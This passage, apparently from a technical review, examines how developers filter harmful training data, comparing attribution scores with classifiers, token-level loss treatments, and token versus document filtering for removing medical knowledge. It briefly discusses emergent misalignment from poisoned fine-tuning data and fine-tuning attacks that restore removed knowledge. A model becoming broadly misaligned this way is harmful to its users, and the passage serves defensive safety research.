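Attribution scores depend on the examples of bad behavior used to compute them, and a developer usually needs a classifier or human labels to find those examples. IF-Guide used Detoxify both to choose its toxic examples and to measure the results. Coalson and colleagues also rated the same Pythia-1B continuations with a second classifier, built to catch subtler toxicity such as stereotypes. By that measure, IF-Guide cut the toxic share from 56% to 23%, a much smaller reduction than the ninefold drop measured with Detoxify. The number of examples also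 matters. With 1,000 examples, 19% of prompts still drew toxic text from the 410-million-parameter model, while 10,000 examples worked about as well as the full 84,000.

Including harmless prompts in the test set also changes the influence ranking of training examples. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) ranked 200 training examples by influence using different test sets. The rankings from two sets of only harmful prompts had a correlation of 0.86 with each other. Their correlation with the ranking from a set that also included harmless prompts was lower, at 0.63 to 0.72.

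TOSS is equally sensitive to the harmful copy. With Llama-2-7B, cutting that copy's training set from 1,300 examples to 1,000 and then 500 lowered TOSS's win rate on HEx-PHI from 70% to 56% and then 44%, which is worse than using no defense. Two rounds of TOSS-Pro raised all three win rates to about 74%, so TOSS-Pro can make up for a poorly trained harmful copy if the customer's data contain enough harmful examples to learn from.

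### Disagreement with classifiers

Attribution methods and classifiers often select different data. The best evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model harmful in general. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence lowered this to about 40%, while removing the 20% with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55%. Removing the 20% that WildGuard, a safety classifier, rated most harmful made no significant difference.

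In a second experiment, half of the advice was good. WildGuard rated a bad example as more harmful than a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 92% for the influence score. Filtering by influence still reduced misalignment at least as well as filtering with WildGuard, because some bad advice did much more damage than the rest.

Reddy and colleagues compared their gradient filter with an 8-billion-parameter language model that graded every example for safety. Each filter removed a fifth of the same dataset. The gradient filter lowered the success rate of an automated attack on three small models by 7 to 11 points, while the language model's filter changed it by at most 2 points. The language model removed about 15.5% of the examples from each of three maths sources, while the gradient filter removed between 8% and 19%. The gradient filter removed some kinds of examples more often, including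 those with failed Python runs. Reddy and colleagues caution that they have not shown such examples cause the harm.

Attribution methods don't fully agree either. *Concept Influence* (2026) found that gradient-based scores resembled each other, while scores based on directions in a model's activations formed a separate group. Simple direction-based scores worked well when the fine-tuning data resembled the test, but sometimes failed completely when the data and test were very different, as with maths problems.

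All of these comparisons are between whole examples. Coalson and colleagues' test of a classifier doesn't settle the question for tokens, because they used Detoxify to flag whole sequences. Penalizing every token in those sequences raised the 410-million-parameter model's perplexity from 20.8 to 88.4. A token classifier would have left most of that text unpenalized, so the increase comes at least partly from flagging whole sequences.

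Influence scores from different models also pick out different tokens. On average, only 45% of the tokens selected for IF-Guide using one stand-in model were also selected using another, though chance overlap would be about 2%. Training with either selection still gave similar toxicity and fluency. Paulo and colleagues found that scores were less interchangeable for bad advice. Filtering OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama models usually worked worse than filtering with OLMo's own, and some of the rankings were negatively correlated. Toxic language may be similar enough across web pages that many different selections would reduce it, while the effect of a piece of bad advice seems to depend more on the model trained on it.

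## What training does with a flagged token

After a classifier or attribution method flags a token, the developer can give it a smaller loss weight, mask its loss, replace it with a placeholder, penalize the model for predicting it, or train on a rewritten passage instead. These treatments differ in how strongly they raise or lower the token's probability and in whether the model still learns from the token as context.

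### The gradient on a token's logit

The last step of a language model's computation gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If $a_j$ is the logit of token $j$, its probability is

$$p_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_m e^{a_m}}$$

Let $k$ be the token that actually came next. Its ordinary loss is $-\log p_k = -a_k + \log \sum_m e^{a_m}$, and differentiating this gives

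$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_k} = p_k - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_j} = p_j \quad (j \neq k)$$

Training moves each logit in the direction opposite its gradient. The gradient is negative for the actual next token, so its logit rises, and positive for all other tokens, so their logits fall.

Unlikelihood loss replaces $-\log p_k$ with $-\log(1-p_k)$, which grows as the model gives the unwanted token $k$ more probability. The derivative of this loss with respect to $p_k$ is $1/(1-p_k)$, and the derivative of $p_k$ with respect to its own logit is $p_k(1-p_k)$. Multiplying them gives the gradient with respect to the logit, $p_k$, which is positive, so gradient descent lowers the logit.

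Suppose the vocabulary has only three words. After "That", the model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.2, "man" 0.5 and "dog" 0.3. The next word in the training text is "idiot", which a scorer has flagged. The table shows the gradient on each logit. IF-Guide uses the reversed loss as its penalty, giving flagged tokens a weight of −1.

| Treatment | idiot | man | dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | −0.8 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
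| Weight of 0.1 | −0.08 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Loss masking or token removal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlikelihood loss | +0.2 | −0.125 | −0.075 |
| Reversed loss | +0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Rewriting "idiot" as "man" | +0.2 | −0.5 | +0.3 |

Rewriting a flagged token lowers its logit exactly as much as unlikelihood loss does, because ordinary loss lowers the logit of every token except the one that comes next. Unlikelihood loss raises the logits of all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, while rewriting raises only the replacement's logit.

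By the same rule, ordinary loss slightly lowers the probability of a masked word such as "idiot" wherever it was plausible but the text continued with another word. If the mask covers every occurrence of a word, training only ever lowers its probability, even though no loss penalizes it directly.

### Two ways to penalize a token

*Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced unlikelihood loss to reduce repetition. In the original model's continuations, 43% of short word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Keeping the ordinary loss on the true next token and adding an unlikelihood loss on words that had already appeared cut the repeats to 27%. Fine-tuning the model further, with a penalty on repeats in its own generated text, cut them to 5%, and perplexity rose only from 24.6 to 25.4.

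When unlikelihood loss penalizes a word, its gradient still pushes up the true next token's logit, as Welleck and colleagues point out. Lin, Han and Joty (2021) argue in *Straight to the Gradient* that the loss can nevertheless work against the true token. When the penalized word has a probability above one half, the gradient on the true token's logit gets larger as that token becomes more likely, and they argue that training would lower the token's probability to shrink the gradient. But training follows the gradient instead of trying to shrink it. The objection also doesn't apply to harmful tokens, because there the unwanted token is itself the next token. Unlikelihood loss replaces the ordinary loss at that position, so there is no other target to protect.

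Their experiments are better evidence that unlikelihood training can worsen a model's predictions. On Wikipedia text, it raised perplexity from 13.2 to 16.1. Their own method, which trains the model harder on words it hasn't used yet, raised perplexity only to 14.2 and reduced repetition more than unlikelihood training did.

The reversed loss has a gradient of $1-p$ on the flagged token, while the unlikelihood loss has a gradient of $p$. The difference matters most when a scorer flags whole sentences. The table uses the invented probabilities for "That idiot stole my bike" from the first section, with every word flagged.

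| Token | Probability | Gradient, unlikelihood loss | Gradient, reversed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| That | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| idiot | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| stole | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| my | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| bike | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Unlikelihood loss pushes hardest on "my", which accounts for 71% of the total, and hardly affects "idiot", because the model already gave that word a low probability. With a coarse scorer, most of the penalty can therefore fall on predictable, harmless words. The reversed loss pushes hardest on "idiot", but its push does not fade as the word becomes less likely. The gradient approaches 1 as the probability approaches zero, so training can keep lowering the loss without limit. This probably explains why training broke down when Coalson and colleagues strengthened the penalty, and it may explain some of the fluency their models lost at the normal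 strength.

### Gradients that survive a mask

A language model uses its internal representation of a token to predict the next token, and later positions use that representation through attention. Masking a token's loss removes only some of the gradients that shape its representation. Suppose the text is "That pretentious idiot stole my bike" and the loss is masked on "pretentious" and "idiot".

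| Token the model has just read | Token it predicts there | Does the loss count? |
|---|---|---|
| That | pretentious | No |
| pretentious | idiot | No |
| idiot | stole | Yes |
| stole | my | Yes |
| my | bike | Yes |

The representation of "pretentious" has no loss of its own, since the word it should predict is masked. But the model uses it at the next three positions, and the gradients of those three losses flow back through attention and change it to make "stole", "my" and "bike" easier to predict, for instance by encoding that the writer is angry and about to accuse someone. Wang and colleagues rely on this indirect signal. The last word of a masked span gets a more direct signal, because its representation has to predict the first unmasked word.

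The same path can teach the model knowledge that the developer wants to keep out. If a masked sentence gives a step in a dangerous procedure and an unmasked one describes the result, the model can lower its loss by learning what the step does.

Token removal replaces "pretentious" with a placeholder, so the model never reads the word and no gradient from this sentence changes how it represents it. Rathi and Radford also mask the loss on the placeholder, since the model would otherwise learn to write it. In their experiments, models trained with removal needed more fine-tuning to regain the missing knowledge than models trained with loss masking.

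Removal also takes information out of the context. After "That" and two placeholders, the model cannot tell whether the original words were "pretentious idiot" or "kind stranger". Gradients from the losses on later tokens train the model to represent the placeholder as an average of everything the scorer flags. These gradients also still reach the unflagged words, so a model can learn a good deal about a removed word from a passage that describes it in harmless terms.

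### Dividing by the kept tokens

Dividing a masked loss by the number of kept tokens increases each kept token's weight. If training keeps 60% of tokens, that weight is multiplied by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Dividing by the total number of tokens instead leaves each kept token's weight unchanged but makes the batch's gradient smaller.

In plain gradient descent, the choice is equivalent to changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, by a factor of 1.67. It matters less with Adam and its variants, the optimizers most developers use. They divide each parameter's step by a running measure of its recent gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor.

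A factor that changes from batch to batch does not cancel. If training keeps 60% of one batch and 90% of the next, dividing by the number of kept tokens gives the first batch's tokens 1.5 times the weight of the second's. The effect is greater if a program averages the loss within each document first. If nine tenths of a document's tokens are masked, each remaining token counts ten times as much as usual. The remaining tokens are the harmless ones closest to the flagged material, and may include harmful ones that the scorer missed.

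Normalizing by the sum of the weights can fail when the loss on flagged tokens is reversed. With 2% of tokens at a weight of −1, the sum is 96% of the token count, which is harmless. If half of a batch were flagged, the sum would be zero and the normalized loss would be undefined. The loss that Coalson and colleagues define does not divide by this sum.

### Fractional weights

A fractional weight $w$ multiplies the whole gradient, so the gradient on the flagged token's logit is $w(p-1)$. A weight of 0.1 slows learning at that position to a tenth of its usual speed, but the model still learns to write the token.

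Many fractional schemes weight every token and use no flags at all. Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, borrow a formula from search engines, which rank words highly if they are frequent in one document and rare in others. They multiply the number of times a token occurs in its sequence by

$$\text{idf}(v) = \log\frac{1+N}{1+\text{df}(v)} + 1$$

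where $N$ is the number of sequences in the 16 most recent small batches, and $\text{df}(v)$ is how many of them contain token $v$. They then rescale the weights to average 1, so that the usual learning rates still suit the model.

The weights are meant to stop a model from memorizing its training text. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned five models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters on 20,000 sequences plus 100 passages repeated ten times each. They then gave each model the start of each passage and measured the longest stretch it reproduced exactly. The weights shortened this stretch by 14% on average, but it was only two to five tokens long without them, because the researchers trained just a small set of added parameters. When they trained all the parameters of the smallest model, the weights cut the average from 8.3 tokens to 3.5 and the longest from 128 to 18.

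Li, Larson and Leach attribute the result to the weights reducing the influence of common words, but their formula does not always do this. With batches of eight sequences, $N$ is 128. "The" would appear in nearly all of them and have an idf of about 1, while a word found in only one sequence would have an idf of about 5.2. But "the" might occur 12 times in a sequence of 256 tokens, so each occurrence would get a weight of 12 before rescaling, compared with 10.3 for a rare word that occurs twice. The weights may therefore reduce memorization for some other reason, such as giving more weight to repeated words than to words that appear once.

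A second scheme resembles excess loss. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation*, train models to read long inputs as separate blocks that cannot attend to each other. This saves computation, because a model can reuse its work on a block when the same text appears in another input. Some tokens become much harder to predict without access to the other blocks, and the researchers give these more weight. For Qwen models the weight is

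$$w_i = 0.2\,\max\left(\ell_i^{\text{block}} - \ell_i^{\text{full}},\; 0\right) + 0.1$$

where both losses come from a frozen copy of the original model, once with blocks and once with ordinary attention. A token whose loss rises from 1 to 4 gets a weight of 0.7. A token whose loss stays the same or falls gets 0.1, because the formula clips negative differences to zero. For Llama models, the multiplier is 0.5 instead of 0.2, and the first token would get 1.6.

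Without these weights, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on a set of long-text tasks fell from 40.9 to 38.7. Scores fell from 46.2 to 39.9 on questions about a single document and from 66.3 to 45.5 on a set of synthetic tasks, but rose from 37.6 to 42.9 on questions across several documents. Part of the average gain from the weights could come from giving more influence to a second loss, which keeps the model close to the original. The researchers do not rescale the weights to average 1, and most tokens probably have weights well below 1, so the weighting probably shrinks the main loss relative to the second.

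### Reward weights against conditional training

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared fractional weights with other treatments from the start of pretraining. They scored every sentence, or every line of code, with a reward $R$ that is lower for worse text. For toxic language, the reward is minus the probability of toxicity according to Detoxify. In reward-weighted regression, every token in the sentence gets the weight

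$$w = e^{R/\beta}$$

The setting $\beta$ controls how sharply the weight falls as the toxicity rating rises. With $\beta = 1$, a sentence rated 90% likely to be toxic keeps a weight of 0.41, so the model still learns a lot from it. With $\beta = 0.1$, its weight is about 0.0001, so it is practically masked, but the weight of a sentence rated only 5% likely to be toxic also drops to 0.61.

A variant called advantage-weighted regression trains the model to estimate the reward at each token and subtracts that estimate from $R$. The weight then depends on whether the sentence is better or worse than expected. An insult in a thread full of worse insults can get a weight above 1, so the method seems poorly suited to keeping a model from writing insults.

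Conditional training puts a marker before each sentence, "good" if the sentence's reward passes a threshold and "bad" if it doesn't, and then trains on all the text with the ordinary unweighted loss. To generate text, developers prompt the model with the "good" marker.

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens for each of three goals: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information, and writing Python code in a standard style. They used the same scorers to rate the text the models generated. As a rough measure of general ability, they also compared each model's predictions with those of GPT-3 (or Codex, for code). Both kinds of reward weights improved the text only slightly and reduced ability significantly. Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and was the only method that balanced both measures well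 on all three goals.

The reward weights matched or beat conditional training on a test of writing working code. Unlikelihood loss greatly reduced toxicity and resisted adversarial prompts better than any other method, but it did much less to keep personal information out of the output or improve code style. Models trained with it to avoid toxicity were also very bad at predicting the last word of a passage.

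Conditional training probably works well partly because it discards no text. A harmless sentence mislabeled "bad" still trains the model at full weight, only in the wrong category. The drawback is that the model learns to write toxic text after the "bad" marker. Wang and colleagues object that anyone with access to the model's parameters could exploit this, which is a reason to prefer masking for openly released models.

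### Rewriting the span

Rewriting changes the text before training, so the flagged words are neither targets nor context, and the model trains on the replacement with ordinary loss. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrite toxic text in the following steps:

1. Fine-tune a small language model on the toxic text.
2. Prompt a second, ordinary model to rewrite each text without toxicity while keeping its meaning.
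3. At each token of the rewrite, measure how far the two models' predictions differ. Lower the logits of the tokens that the toxic model favors most over the ordinary one.
4. Produce several rewrites at different levels of randomness. Keep the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and similar meaning.

In step 3, the size of the reduction depends on the difference $\delta$ between the two models' predictions:

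$$s = \frac{\ln(1+\delta)}{1+\ln(1+\delta)}$$

The method subtracts $s$ times the absolute value of the toxic model's logit. If the two models agree, $s$ is zero and the ordinary model's logits don't change. A larger difference increases both $s$ and the number of tokens whose logits the method lowers. The canary-model and TOSS scores use the same comparison, but here it steers generation instead of scoring existing text. The paper describes the method as rewriting toxic spans, but the ordinary model regenerates the whole text, so harmless words can change too.

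Shao and colleagues rewrote a collection of hate speech and fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the rewritten text. The share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 42% to 18%. They used Detoxify both to choose among the rewrites and to measure the models, so the measured drop is probably too large. They propose the method for pretraining data, but they fine-tuned models that were already trained.

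*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), a study of emergent misalignment, compared correcting 1,712 poisoned fine-tuning examples with deleting them. Training on the corrected examples gave a misalignment rate of 19.5%, which was 7.3 points lower than deletion and 9.0 points lower than leaving the examples alone. When only 10% of the examples were edited, the advantage over deletion was 3.6 points, which could be due to chance over three runs. Correction also improved the model's answers to medical questions, because the model could learn to do the task properly from corrected examples but not from deleted ones. The study corrected whole examples, so it is unknown whether correcting single spans would help as much.

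A rewriter limited to the flagged span can leave harm behind. Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, had people compare rewrites that focused on marked spans with unguided rewrites. People liked the two about equally for strongly offensive text but clearly preferred the unguided rewrites for mildly offensive text. Guided rewrites tended to leave some of the harm in place, while unguided ones tended to change too much. Removing the insult from "That idiot stole my bike" is easy, but a sneering paragraph with no rude words may need a complete rewrite.

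### What a false alarm does

To compare the treatments, suppose a word follows a certain context 20% of the time in a very large corpus. With any nonnegative weights, the loss is lowest when the word's probability equals its share of the total weight. With unlikelihood loss or rewriting, each flagged occurrence counts toward the other words' share instead. The table gives the probability an ideal model would learn for a harmful word flagged in three quarters of its occurrences, and for a harmless word flagged by mistake in a quarter of them.

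| Treatment | Harmful word (ideally 0%) | Harmless word (ideally 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 20% | 20% |
| Weight of 0.1 | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| Loss masking or token removal | 5.9% | 15.8% |
| Unlikelihood loss or rewriting | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| Reversed loss | 0% | 11.1% |

Masking a harmless word therefore gives the model less practice at writing it, but the unflagged occurrences mostly make up for this. Token removal affects the word's probability in the same way and also removes the word from the context of every later prediction. The reversed loss does by far the most damage because each false alarm cancels a correct example. If more than half of a harmless word's occurrences were flagged, the reversed loss would drive its probability to zero, despite the unflagged occurrences.

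A penalty in one context also changes predictions in similar ones. The calculation above, which puts unlikelihood loss barely above masking in risk, ignores this effect because it assumes that the model learns each context separately. Wang and colleagues found that unlikelihood loss on possibly toxic sentences slightly degraded their model, so they applied it only to sentences rated almost certainly toxic, while their mask covered both groups. Even so, the model with the penalty had a perplexity of 17.9 on harmless Reddit text, compared with 17.1 for the masked model. The two models had equal perplexity on the general text that made up most of their training.

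Rewriting can be the least harmful way to treat text flagged by mistake, if the rewriter leaves it almost unchanged, because the model keeps both the training target and the context. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) applied several rewriting methods to a set of ordinary instruction examples and trained four models on each version. Average benchmark scores generally rose, and one method raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's instruction-following score by 8.1 points, but two of the methods lowered the average for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Benchmarks like these would not catch a rewriter that replaced a correct drug dose with a wrong one, and the model would learn the error at full weight.

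## Removing a body of knowledge by filtering its tokens

Rathi and Radford compared loss masking, token removal and document filtering as ways to keep a whole subject out of a model. They trained models from scratch with each method, then tested the models' knowledge and how quickly they could relearn the subject.

### A model without medicine

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the forget domain because it is common on the web and existing exams test it. They could not train models large enough to learn much about weapons, so a filter for weapons knowledge would have had little to remove. Biology was the hardest part of the retain domain to preserve because it shares so much vocabulary with medicine.

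They trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that also supplied their classifier's test set. In early trials on general web text, even their largest model did badly on medical benchmarks. They trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, in four versions: unfiltered, document-filtered, loss-masked and token-removed. Training was compute-optimal, at about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models trained on roughly 36 billion tokens.

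Rathi and Radford measured each model's loss on medical articles from PubMed, biology articles from bioRxiv, and general academic text from arXiv and PhilPapers. Claude Sonnet 4 removed misplaced documents from each set. A second pass removed individual tokens that did not belong, using the same sparse autoencoder method that produced the token classifier's training labels. This probably favors token filtering somewhat, because the medical test then counts mainly the kind of token that the filter learned to find.

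### The same loss of medicine, less loss of biology

A stricter filter removes more medical text but also more biology text, so which kind of filter looks better can depend on the setting. Rathi and Radford therefore varied the strictness of both filters, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting and plotted its medical loss against its biology loss.

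Across the range, token filtering gave a lower biology loss than document filtering at the same medical loss. Rathi and Radford call this a Pareto improvement, meaning that one measure improves without the other getting worse. Token filtering probably did better because about half the tokens in the documents flagged as medical were not medical, and a token filter can keep them.

Glarou and Jaggi later compared document filtering with token removal on models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, also with medicine as the forget domain. At the largest size, both filters removed 20% of the tokens. The researchers measured the loss on the correct answers to exam questions. The numbers below are increases in that loss over an unfiltered model of the same size.

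| 1.03 billion parameters | Medical questions | Biology questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token removal | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |

Token removal did more than twice as much damage as document filtering to both medicine and biology. Both filters raised medical loss by about three points for each point of biology loss, and the ratios were similar at the smaller sizes. These results do not contradict the sweep, because Glarou and Jaggi did not try a stricter document filter that would match token removal on medicine. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that such a filter would damage biology more than token removal does. Still, at the settings a developer might choose, token removal also damages neighboring subjects.

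### How compute slowdown is calculated

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, since nobody knows offhand what a medical loss of 3.2 instead of 2.6 means for a model's abilities. Rathi and Radford convert them into amounts of training computation. The loss of an unfiltered model falls roughly as a power of the computation $C$ spent on training it:

$$L_b(C) = k\,C^{-\alpha}$$

With logarithmic scales on both axes, this is a straight line. Suppose a filtered model trained with computation $C_f$ ends with medical loss $L_f$. Solving the equation for $C$ gives the computation $C_b$ that an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss, and the compute slowdown is the ratio of the two:

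$$C_b = \left(\frac{k}{L_f}\right)^{1/\alpha}, \qquad \text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b} = \left(\frac{L_f}{L_b(C_f)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Rathi and Radford invert this ratio, expressing it as the fraction of the computation an unfiltered model would need. They interpolate between their trained models instead of fitting a single line.

In an invented example, an unfiltered model has a medical loss of 4.00 after 1 unit of computation, 3.20 after 10 units and 2.56 after 100. A filtered model trained with 100 units has a loss of 3.20. The unfiltered model reaches that loss with 10 units, so the slowdown is 10. If the filtered model's loss were 4.00, the slowdown would be 100. Each 25% increase in the loss multiplies the slowdown by ten because $\alpha$ is small (about 0.1). A slowdown of 7,000 would correspond to a loss only about 2.4 times that of an unfiltered model trained with the same computation.

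### Thirty times against seven thousand

For the largest models, document filtering gave about a 30-fold slowdown on medical text, and token removal gave more than a 7,000-fold slowdown. Rathi and Radford plot a curve for loss masking but do not state a number for it in the text. In their abstract, they attribute the 7,000-fold slowdown to "token filtering" in general, but that result is for removal.

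These slowdowns can be converted to equivalent model sizes because, in compute-optimal training, parameters and tokens grow in proportion, so computation grows with the square of model size. A 30-fold slowdown means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters.

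The smallest model had 61 million parameters and used about 1/900 as much computation as the largest. If the unfiltered series also started at that size, the 7,000 estimate comes from extending the line well past the smallest model measured. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, though it would still be far above 30.

The slowdown also grew with model size for every kind of filter. The reason is that medical loss fell more slowly with added computation in filtered models than in unfiltered ones. If $\alpha_f$ is the filtered models' exponent, the formula gives

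$$\text{slowdown} \propto C^{\,1-\alpha_f/\alpha}$$

For example, if the filtered exponent were half the unfiltered one, a hundredfold increase in computation would raise the slowdown tenfold. Unfiltered models gain more from extra training because the extra text contains more medicine, while filtered models can learn medicine only from the text the filter missed and from what they can infer from other subjects.

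Text loss may exaggerate the effect of token filtering. Rathi and Radford point out that it favors loss masking, because masking acts directly on the loss for medical tokens. A model could also predict medical words badly and still understand them well enough to answer questions. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the 1.8-billion-parameter models on exams and on questions from the public.

### Medical exams and health questions

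The researchers first fine-tuned the models on 122,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly about reading comprehension and everyday reasoning, to teach them the format. They then tested the models on questions from Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA), questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam (MedQA-USMLE), and the medical parts of MMLU.

All the filtered models scored near chance on the first two tests. Token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on the licensing questions and on the medical parts of MMLU. Outside biology and medicine, filtering had no visible effect on MMLU scores. Rathi and Radford write in the text that no retained subject suffered noticeably, but in the figure caption they mention a slight drop in biology from token filtering. The same pattern appeared when they skipped the fine-tuning and used the lowest-loss answer as each model's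 choice.

Scores near chance are weaker evidence here that filtering worked than they would be in a large model. Even without filtering, a model with 1.8 billion parameters does poorly on these medical exams, so filtering could not lower its scores much. The researchers had also tried the exams on smaller models, but even the unfiltered ones did too poorly to show whether filtering worked.

To test the models on open-ended questions, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned them on 460,000 chat examples and asked them common health questions from HealthSearchQA. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was in fluent English, tried to address the question, and was factually correct. An answer could count as correct without answering the question.

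The paper's text and figure caption give different numbers for this result. According to the text, token-filtered models were 4 times less coherent and relevant than the unfiltered model and 10 times less correct. According to the caption, correctness fell by up to 20 times, and relevance and coherence by 3 times. The caption's "up to" may refer to the worse of the two token-filtered models, which would explain the gap in correctness but not the smaller drop in relevance and coherence. Document filtering did less damage. On ordinary instructions from another dataset, all the models did about equally well, with a very slight loss from filtering in a single run.

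In sample answers about how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food and the bacterium responsible. The document-filtered model also gave food as the source but listed the wrong germs, such as Salmonella. The loss-masked model attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. The token-removed model described it as a new, larger cell that forms through cell division. When asked to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models described a cold at least partly as a low temperature.

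Many of these false answers are fluent, and a user might believe them. A developer who removes a subject would therefore still want the model to decline questions about it, which requires refusal training after pretraining.

### Retraining the models on medical text

Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can fine-tune it on the subject that was filtered out. Rathi and Radford simulated this attack by fine-tuning each model on PubMed articles until its medical loss matched that of an unfiltered model of the same size. For each model, they chose the learning rate that reached that loss fastest.

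They compared filtering with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which tries to disable a subject in a model that has already learned it. RMU fine-tunes the model with two goals. On text from the forget domain, it pushes the model's internal activity toward a fixed random direction, so that later layers receive noise. On other text, it keeps the activity as it was:

$$L = \lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + a\,\lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

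Here $h$ is the activity in a middle layer, $x_f$ is text from the forget domain and $x_r$ is text from the retain domain. The vector $u$ is the random direction, $c$ sets its length, and $h_0$ is the activity of the original model. The constant $a$ sets how strongly RMU protects the retained text. Rathi and Radford used PubMed as the forget text and books from Project Gutenberg as the retain text. They ran RMU for 1,000 steps, well past the point where the medical loss stopped rising quickly.

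RMU looked very effective before the attack, with a medical loss three times that of the token-removed model. But the loss fell steeply after a few steps of fine-tuning. RMU seems to have blocked the model's access to its medical knowledge while leaving most of it in place. The filtered models improved more gradually because they had to learn the material. The table gives the results for models with 1.8 billion parameters.

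| Method | Tokens needed to recover, relative to RMU | Compute slowdown before retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1 | not given |
| Document filtering | 1.5 | about 30 |
| Loss masking | 3 | curve only |
| Token removal | 13 | more than 7,000 |

Token removal therefore took about four times as much retraining to undo as loss masking, and nearly nine times as much as document filtering. The gap with masking is the clearest numerical sign that masked tokens leak knowledge through the context. The gap with document filtering is much smaller than the gap in slowdowns, where token removal's 7,000 is more than 200 times document filtering's 30. A model that starts far behind can still catch up quickly once it trains on the right text.

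Larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to relearn the medical knowledge, whichever removal method the researchers had used. The share fell fastest for RMU. If the trend continues, RMU would fall further behind filtering in larger models, but an attacker would also need a smaller share of pretraining compute to undo any of the methods.

### A smaller advantage in a second experiment

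Glarou and Jaggi found a much smaller benefit from token removal. Their table lists how many million PubMed tokens each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on PubMed text. They applied RMU to models that had already gone through document filtering, so their RMU results are not comparable with Rathi and Radford's.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering and RMU | Token removal | Document filtering and suppression |
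|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Token removal resisted retraining for 1.26 times as many tokens as document filtering at the smallest model size and 2.16 times as many at the largest. Part of the increase at the largest size may come from a stricter setting, because Glarou and Jaggi removed 20% of tokens at that size and 15% at the others. Their document filter also removed 20% of the corpus, which may make it stricter than Rathi and Radford's. They did not test a 1.8-billion-parameter model, where the gap could be wider. In both experiments, token removal resisted retraining better than document filtering, but the size of the advantage seems to depend heavily on the settings.

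The absolute numbers are also small. A token-removed model with a billion parameters needed about 230,000 tokens to catch up, perhaps a few dozen journal articles. But in *Deep Ignorance*, document-filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. The main reason for the difference is probably that the two projects used different criteria for recovery. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to questions close to weapons work. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the loss on PubMed text matched that of a model trained on web pages, and a filtered model can close part of that gap by learning how journal articles are written.

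Their longer attacks, which continued fine-tuning the two largest models to 0.08% of the pretraining budget (about 16 million tokens for the largest), support this reading. By then every model had long since matched an unfiltered model's loss on PubMed text, but the token-removed models still had a higher loss on medical exam questions than the document-filtered ones. Matching an unfiltered model's loss on medical text is therefore weak evidence that a model has recovered its medical knowledge. These results come from a single fine-tuning run per model.

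Glarou and Jaggi got more resistance, shown in the last column of the table, by filtering out medical documents and then training the model to do worse on the most medical of them. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the model's loss on those documents. This is the reversed loss from the previous section, applied to whole documents in separate steps. The learning rate for these steps was five times the ordinary one (three times at the largest size). They kept separate running averages of the gradients for the two kinds of step, so that one did not distort the other.

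At a billion parameters, undoing this suppression took 20 times as much retraining as undoing document filtering alone. The suppression raised the loss on general text by only 0.01 and hurt performance on biology questions less than token removal did (+0.59 against +1.01). Starting it later in training made it even harder to undo, but the 521-million-parameter model then lost more general and biological knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi did not combine suppression with token filtering, although the two should be compatible.

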